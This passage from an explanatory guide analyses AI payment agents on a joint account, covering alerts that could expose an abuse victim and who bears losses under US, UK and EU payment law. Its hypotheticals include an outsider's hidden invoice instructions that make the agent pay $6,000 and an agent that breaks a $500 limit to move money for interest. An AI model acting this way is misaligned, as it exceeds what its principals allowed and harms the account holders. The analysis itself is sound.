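An alert that protects Ana when Ben is emptying the account can endanger her when she is leaving him, and both cases are common enough to matter. In the 2024 survey, 6% of women had money stolen by a partner or ex-partner, and the figures above imply that economic abuse kept about 3.5% from leaving. The survey didn't measure how often payment alerts caused harm.

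| Response to a large transfer | If Ben is emptying the account | If Ana is leaving an abusive Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Send it | Ana may lose everything | She gets the money, and the agent doesn't alert him |
| Hold it and tell only the person who asked | The money stays unless he uses the app | She can choose another route, and the agent doesn't alert him |
| Hold it and alert the other holder | Ana has time to act | Ben learns of her plans |
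| Have the bank require both approvals | The money stays | Ben can block her, and probably learns of the dispute |
| Have the bank freeze the account | The money stays, but Ana can't use it either | She may be unable to reach her wages |

The agent's best default is therefore still to hold the transfer and tell only the person who asked, though this won't stop Ben from using the app. Ana could set up balance alerts from the bank on her own phone, which would also cover withdrawals made without the agent. Ben can do the same, so before she takes money out, she should consider whether he will get an alert.

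The bank's procedure may expose Ana. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank failed to follow its own policy when blocking joint account* describes a bank that blocked a couple's joint home loan without telling either of them, after the husband said they had divorced. The bank's policy was to ask whether there was a dispute and, if so, to tell every holder about the block. Telling every holder is fair to most couples but dangerous for someone hiding her plans. Under the New Zealand ombudsman's guidance, banks should also watch for signs of economic harm and handle them with care. Before Ana reports a dispute, she should ask what the bank will tell Ben, and when.

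If she tells the agent that she is afraid of him, it should reply only in her private conversation and keep the details out of lock-screen notifications. It can offer contact details for a domestic abuse service and suggest that she use a device he can't check. In the 2024 survey, 41% of the women who had experienced economic abuse said the abuser frequently monitored whom they talked to or where they went.

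Ben may also ask the agent whether Ana has tried to move money. The agent shouldn't lie to one of its principals, but it can reply that it doesn't discuss either holder's private requests. It has to give that answer every time, even when Ana has asked for nothing. If it said "no" in those cases, Ben could infer from a refusal that she had tried to move money.

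## Working out who bears the loss after a wrong payment

Suppose $6,000 has left the joint account, and Ana or Ben wants it back. They can claim against the bank, the other holder, or the company that provides the agent. Each claim has its own test, so Ana could lose against the bank and still win against Ben.

The result depends heavily on how the money came to leave. This section uses four versions of the transfer:

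- Ben asked the agent to send $6,000 to his own account, and it did.
- Ben asked for $600, but the agent misread him and sent $6,000 to his account.
- An outsider took control of the agent and had it send $6,000 to the outsider's account.
- Ana and Ben had told the agent never to move more than $500 a month to either of them. Although neither had asked for a transfer, it moved $6,000 to Ben's savings account to earn more interest.

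### When a US bank has to refund a transfer

In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, cover most electronic payments from a consumer's bank account. CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* sets three conditions for an "unauthorized electronic fund transfer": someone other than the consumer started it, that person had no actual authority to do so, and the consumer got no benefit from it. A bank that says a transfer was authorized has to prove it.

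A customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer depends mainly on how quickly he reports it. Regulation E calls a card, code or other means of starting a payment an "access device". Suppose Ben learns on a Monday that a thief has his debit card, and the bank is open all week.

| What the thief takes | When Ben tells the bank | The most Ben can lose |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 on Tuesday | Wednesday | $50 |
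| $6,000 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday | Friday | $150 |
| $6,000 on Thursday | Friday | $500 |
| $6,000 more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an earlier theft | The day after | All $6,000, plus up to $500 for the earlier theft |

Ben's loss is limited to $50 if he reports the theft within two business days of learning of it, and to $500 if he takes longer. In the second row he loses only $150, because he can lose at most $50 from the first two days and the thief took just $100 after that. His loss in the last row has no upper limit. The bank can charge Ben more than the $50 tier allows only if it shows that prompt notice would have prevented the later thefts.

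Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, adds that the bank can't charge the customer for any of the loss unless it has already explained these rules and how to report a problem. Card networks also generally promise that customers lose nothing on unauthorised debit card purchases. If the account agreement includes that promise, the bank has to keep it.

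Carelessness doesn't raise the limits on a customer's liability. A customer who writes the PIN on the card keeps the same protection, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*. The bank can't raise the limits by contract either. Wells Fargo can't make a customer pay more for a transfer that Regulation E counts as unauthorised, even if its terms let it treat an outside AI tool's request as the customer's own.

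### The exception for someone the customer trusted

The limits on a customer's liability don't apply if the customer gave the access device to the person who made the transfer. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a customer who lets a relative or co-worker make transfers is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the permission given. If Ben lends his brother his card to withdraw $100 and his brother takes $6,000, the bank owes Ben nothing. Ben remains liable for his brother's transfers until he tells the bank that his brother may no longer make them.

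Banks have an obvious reason to treat an AI agent like Ben's brother, because they could then argue that the customer should bear the loss. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* calls the question of whether the customer or the bank bears it "largely settled". It says a user who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, generally bears the consequences.

The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for US retail banks, is much less definite. It followed an autumn 2025 symposium with banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates. The paper leaves open whether connecting an agent counts as providing an access device at all, and what happens if the agent exceeds its authority or someone compromises it. This is significant because the group's members would benefit if the exception applied.

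The customer's best argument is that the exception covers a "person", which Regulation E defines as a natural person or an organisation, and software is neither. The bank can answer that the company behind the agent is an organisation, and that Ben gave his password to that company's service. This answer is fairly strong when the agent runs on the company's servers, but weaker when it runs on Ben's laptop and no company receives the password.

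But winning this argument may not get Ben his money back. A transfer counts as unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer started it. If the agent isn't a person, the bank can say that Ben started the transfer himself, using the agent as a tool. The argument is much more useful to Ben when he can point to another human who started the transfer, such as an outsider who hijacked the agent.

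Whether a card token or open banking consent counts as an access device seems to be untested. Regulation E describes an access device as something the consumer can use to start a transfer. If only the agent can use its token, perhaps Ben never gave it an access device. Then the exception wouldn't apply, and neither would the $50 and $500 limits. He would lose nothing if he reported an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement that showed it. But the bank could still argue that the transfer was authorised because the agent had actual authority.

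No regulator appears to have settled who bears the loss when an AI agent makes a wrong payment. Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for handling payment disputes, reports finding no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. A vendor's blog is weak evidence that none exists, so anyone with a dispute should check again.

Deleting the agent's app may not end Ben's responsibility for the agent. If the exception applies, he has to tell the bank that the agent's transfers are no longer authorised. It is unclear whether a notice from Ana would be enough for an agent that Ben connected.

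### Benefit, mistakes and joint holders

In the second and fourth versions, the $6,000 arrives in Ben's own account. This weakens his claim, because a transfer isn't unauthorised if the consumer benefits from it. (The Consumer Bankers Association's paper gets this backwards, describing a benefit to the consumer as turning off the exception.) Ben's benefit may not defeat a claim by Ana, who got nothing, because the regulation refers only to "the consumer" without specifying which account holder that means.

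Ben might instead argue that the misread transfer was an error. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) points out that banks can be liable for an "incorrect" electronic transfer as well as an unauthorised one, and warns that they could end up covering AI agents' mistakes. But the bank would say that it sent exactly the $6,000 the agent requested, which seems a good answer because the mistake happened before the instruction reached the bank.

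Regulation E also has very little on disputes between holders. NAFCU's *Unauthorized EFT?*, a post from a credit union trade group, describes a mother who had a joint account with her young daughter. The credit union gave only the mother a debit card. She later asked for a refund of $500, reporting that her daughter had withdrawn it at a cash machine. NAFCU thought the regulation didn't really address the situation, but noted that the daughter had a right to all the money. Ana would face the same objection if Ben ordered the $6,000 payment himself.

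### An outsider who steals the login or tricks the agent

The customer has a stronger claim when an outsider gains access to the account. The official commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the access device through fraud or robbery. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* apply this to payments made with login details that a thief stole in a data breach or tricked the customer into revealing. If an outsider steals Ben's password from the agent's provider and uses it to make a payment, the FAQs support a refund.

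Courts may be less generous than the CFPB to a customer who was tricked into handing over access. Thompson Coburn's *CFPB provides additional guidance on unauthorized electronic fund transfers* reports the agency's view that such a customer hasn't "furnished" an access device. But in *Merisier v. Bank of America*, a federal appeals court ruled against a customer who had voluntarily supplied the means of access. According to FindLaw, it made no difference whether she had joined in a fraud or been duped. There was substantial evidence that she had joined in, so a later court might treat an innocent victim differently.

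Payments caused by hidden instructions are harder to classify. Suppose an outsider plants text in an invoice that makes the agent send the $6,000. The agent uses Ben's password, so the outsider never obtains it. Ben would say that the outsider started the transfer without authority. The bank would say that the agent started it, using access that Ben had given it, and exceeded its authority. Both descriptions fit the facts, and the regulation has no rule for deciding between them.

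Who bears the loss can also depend on the payment method. Goodwin explains that state commercial law, not Regulation E, governs wire transfers. If the bank and customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, an order generally binds the customer even if it was unauthorised. An agent's choice between an ordinary transfer and a wire may therefore affect how much protection Ben has. It is uncertain whether Regulation E applies to cryptocurrency.

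### Credit cards under Regulation Z

Suppose the agent buys a $6,000 motorbike with a credit card instead. Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, limits the cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50 and makes the card issuer prove that the use was authorised. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, the limit doesn't protect a cardholder if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority".

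Apparent authority is the authority an agent appears to have because of what the cardholder said or did. It can extend beyond a limit the cardholder set privately. If Ben enrols his card with an AI agent and the agent ignores his $500 limit, a shop may reasonably think the agent is acting for him. Whether software can have apparent authority is unsettled, but Goodwin thinks the standard for it arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

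Courts can also rule against cardholders because they benefited from sharing an account. The Consumer Bankers Association cites *Citibank v. Gifesman*, a 2001 Connecticut case in which a man received $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user on his account. He couldn't claim that the purchases were unauthorised, even if someone other than the secondary user had made them.

Credit cards have one large advantage over transfers, which is that a cardholder can dispute a purchase if he didn't accept the goods or the seller didn't deliver them as agreed. If the shop delivers the wrong motorbike, Ben may get his money back even though the agent had full authority to buy one. He shouldn't get it back merely because he dislikes the motorbike the agent chose. Goodwin expects some customers to present such regret as a delivery problem.

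### The UK and EU rules

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU's second Payment Services Directive, on which they are based, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after it finds out. The customer has to report the payment without undue delay, and within 13 months at the latest.

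A customer may have to bear the first £35 in the UK, or €50 in the EU, when somebody misuses a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or other means of payment. The limit does not apply if the customer acted fraudulently, or failed deliberately or through gross negligence to protect the security details. Gross negligence means more than ordinary carelessness, and the EU directive gives the example of keeping the security details beside the card where other people can easily find them. A European customer who writes the PIN on the card may therefore have to bear the whole loss, although doing so would not reduce a customer's protection in the US.

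The bank has to prove gross negligence, and showing that somebody used the correct login isn't necessarily enough. It is unclear whether giving a password to an AI agent counts as gross negligence, but a customer who gives it to an unknown assistant against the bank's warnings would have a weak case.

Ben is safer if the agent uses a regulated payment firm and he approves each payment at his bank. He can then notice if the request is for $6,000 instead of $600, though if he approves it anyway, he has consented. If a payment through the firm turns out to be unauthorised, the bank refunds Ben first and can recover the money from the firm if the firm was responsible.

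Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse many customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 a claim. The scheme wouldn't help Ben if the agent simply made a mistake. It is uncertain whether it would help if a fraudster deceived the agent but never communicated with Ben.

These rules may change. HM Treasury's *Modernising payment services regulation*, a consultation published in July 2026, acknowledges that the UK regulations predate AI agents and asks whether their provisions on consent and unauthorised payments need updating. According to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK payments* (2026), the consultation closed on 6 October, and the core consumer protections would remain in legislation. EU lawmakers have also been working to replace the directive.

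### What chargebacks and signed mandates can prove

A chargeback takes a disputed card payment back from the shop through the card network. The networks offer chargeback rights beyond what US law requires, and the shop usually bears the loss. But a chargeback can't recover the $6,000 that went from the joint account to Ben's own account, because no shop received it.

A digital mandate can be useful evidence about a purchase. If Ben signed a $6,000 budget and the agent bought a motorbike within it, the shop can use the mandate to rebut a claim that he never allowed the purchase. If the agent spent $7,000, Ben can use the mandate against the agent's provider.

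The mandate doesn't include what Ben said before the agent drafted it. Goodwin advises providers to record what the customer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions, and warns that a voice prompt or ticked box isn't enough. For a household agent, that record should also show which account holder saw each request.

Proof that Ben approved a payment does not help him defend against Ana's claim. She already says that he took the money, and his signature helps her prove it. Ben needs evidence that the money was his, that he spent it for her benefit, or that she gave it to him. A signature from Ana would help him more, but it might be ambiguous, because she could have approved the $6,000 transfer for him to pay a roofer rather than to keep.

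### Claims against the agent's provider

Goodwin considers this the most uncertain of the customer's claims. No statute sets out what a provider owes when its agent exceeds its authority, so a court would look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what is in the records.

Some mistakes are easy to identify. If Ben typed $600 and the agent sent $6,000, or if the agent ignored a recorded $500 limit, the provider can hardly argue that the agent followed his instructions. Mistakes are harder to identify when the instructions leave something out. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight meeting every condition the user gave, but with a connection that leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user never mentioned connection time, but obviously wanted a ticket he could use.

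Ben could create a similar problem by asking the agent to move "my share", which might mean $1,800, $2,400 or $4,800. A provider could reasonably defend any of these figures, but it would have trouble explaining why the agent didn't ask Ben which one he meant.

The customer also needs a legal basis for the claim. Breach of contract is the most obvious, but the provider writes the terms of service and may limit its liability in them. US law makes sellers strictly liable for some defective products, but courts often reject such claims when the only harm is lost money. They can reject negligence claims for the same reason. If a provider advertised that its agent always respects spending limits but knew that it didn't, regulators could treat this as deception.

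Even a good claim may not be worth pursuing. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium were sceptical that many customers would bring small claims, because of the time and legal fees. Many providers also require arbitration and prevent customers from suing as a group. If only Ben signed up for the agent, Ana may also have no contract with the provider.

### The four versions compared

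The table assumes that the transfer came from an either-to-sign bank account in a US state that uses net contributions, and that Ana and Ben split the rent equally. The UK and EU column covers only the claim against the bank.

| What happened | Claim against a US bank | Claim against a UK or EU bank | Ana's claim against Ben | Claim against the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben ordered the $6,000 | Probably fails, since Ben had authority | Probably fails, since Ben consented | $4,200 | Ben has none. Ana's is unsettled, but stronger if the agent had promised to ask her |
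| The agent misread $600 as $6,000 | Ben's probably fails, since he got the money. Ana's is unsettled | Fails if Ben approved $6,000 at the bank. Unsettled if the agent used his login | $4,200 if he keeps the money, nothing if he returns $5,400 | Strong evidence of a mistake, but little loss if Ben returns the money |
| An outsider took control | Probably succeeds if the outsider stole the login, subject to the reporting limits. Unsettled if hidden instructions misled the agent | Probably succeeds, less up to £35 or €50, unless the bank proves gross negligence. Unsettled if hidden instructions misled the agent | Usually nothing, since Ben has none of the money. Unsettled if his carelessness let the outsider in | Unsettled, and depends on the provider's security and terms |
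| The agent exceeded the $500 limit | Ben's probably fails. Ana's is unsettled | Unsettled | Probably $4,200, even though he didn't ask for the money | Strongest on the evidence, but the terms may limit it |

If the agent misreads Ben's instruction and he returns $5,400, he has taken only $600. The account then holds $9,000, of which $7,800 is Ana's and $1,200 is his. The provider might still owe them for a late rent payment or an overdraft fee that the mistake caused.

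Ana can't recover the same $4,200 from both Ben and the provider. If the provider pays her first, it may try to recover the money from Ben, since he still has it.

The outsider's theft is the only version in which neither holder ends up with the money. If nobody refunds it, $3,600 remains, and the net contribution rule divides that in proportion to what each had before the theft:

- Ana: 7,800 ÷ 9,600 × $3,600 = $2,925
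- Ben: 1,800 ÷ 9,600 × $3,600 = $675

Ana has therefore lost $4,875 and Ben $1,125. The formula takes no account of fault, even if Ben gave his password to an unsafe agent without telling Ana. To make him bear more of the loss, she would have to persuade a court that he owed her a duty to be careful with their money.
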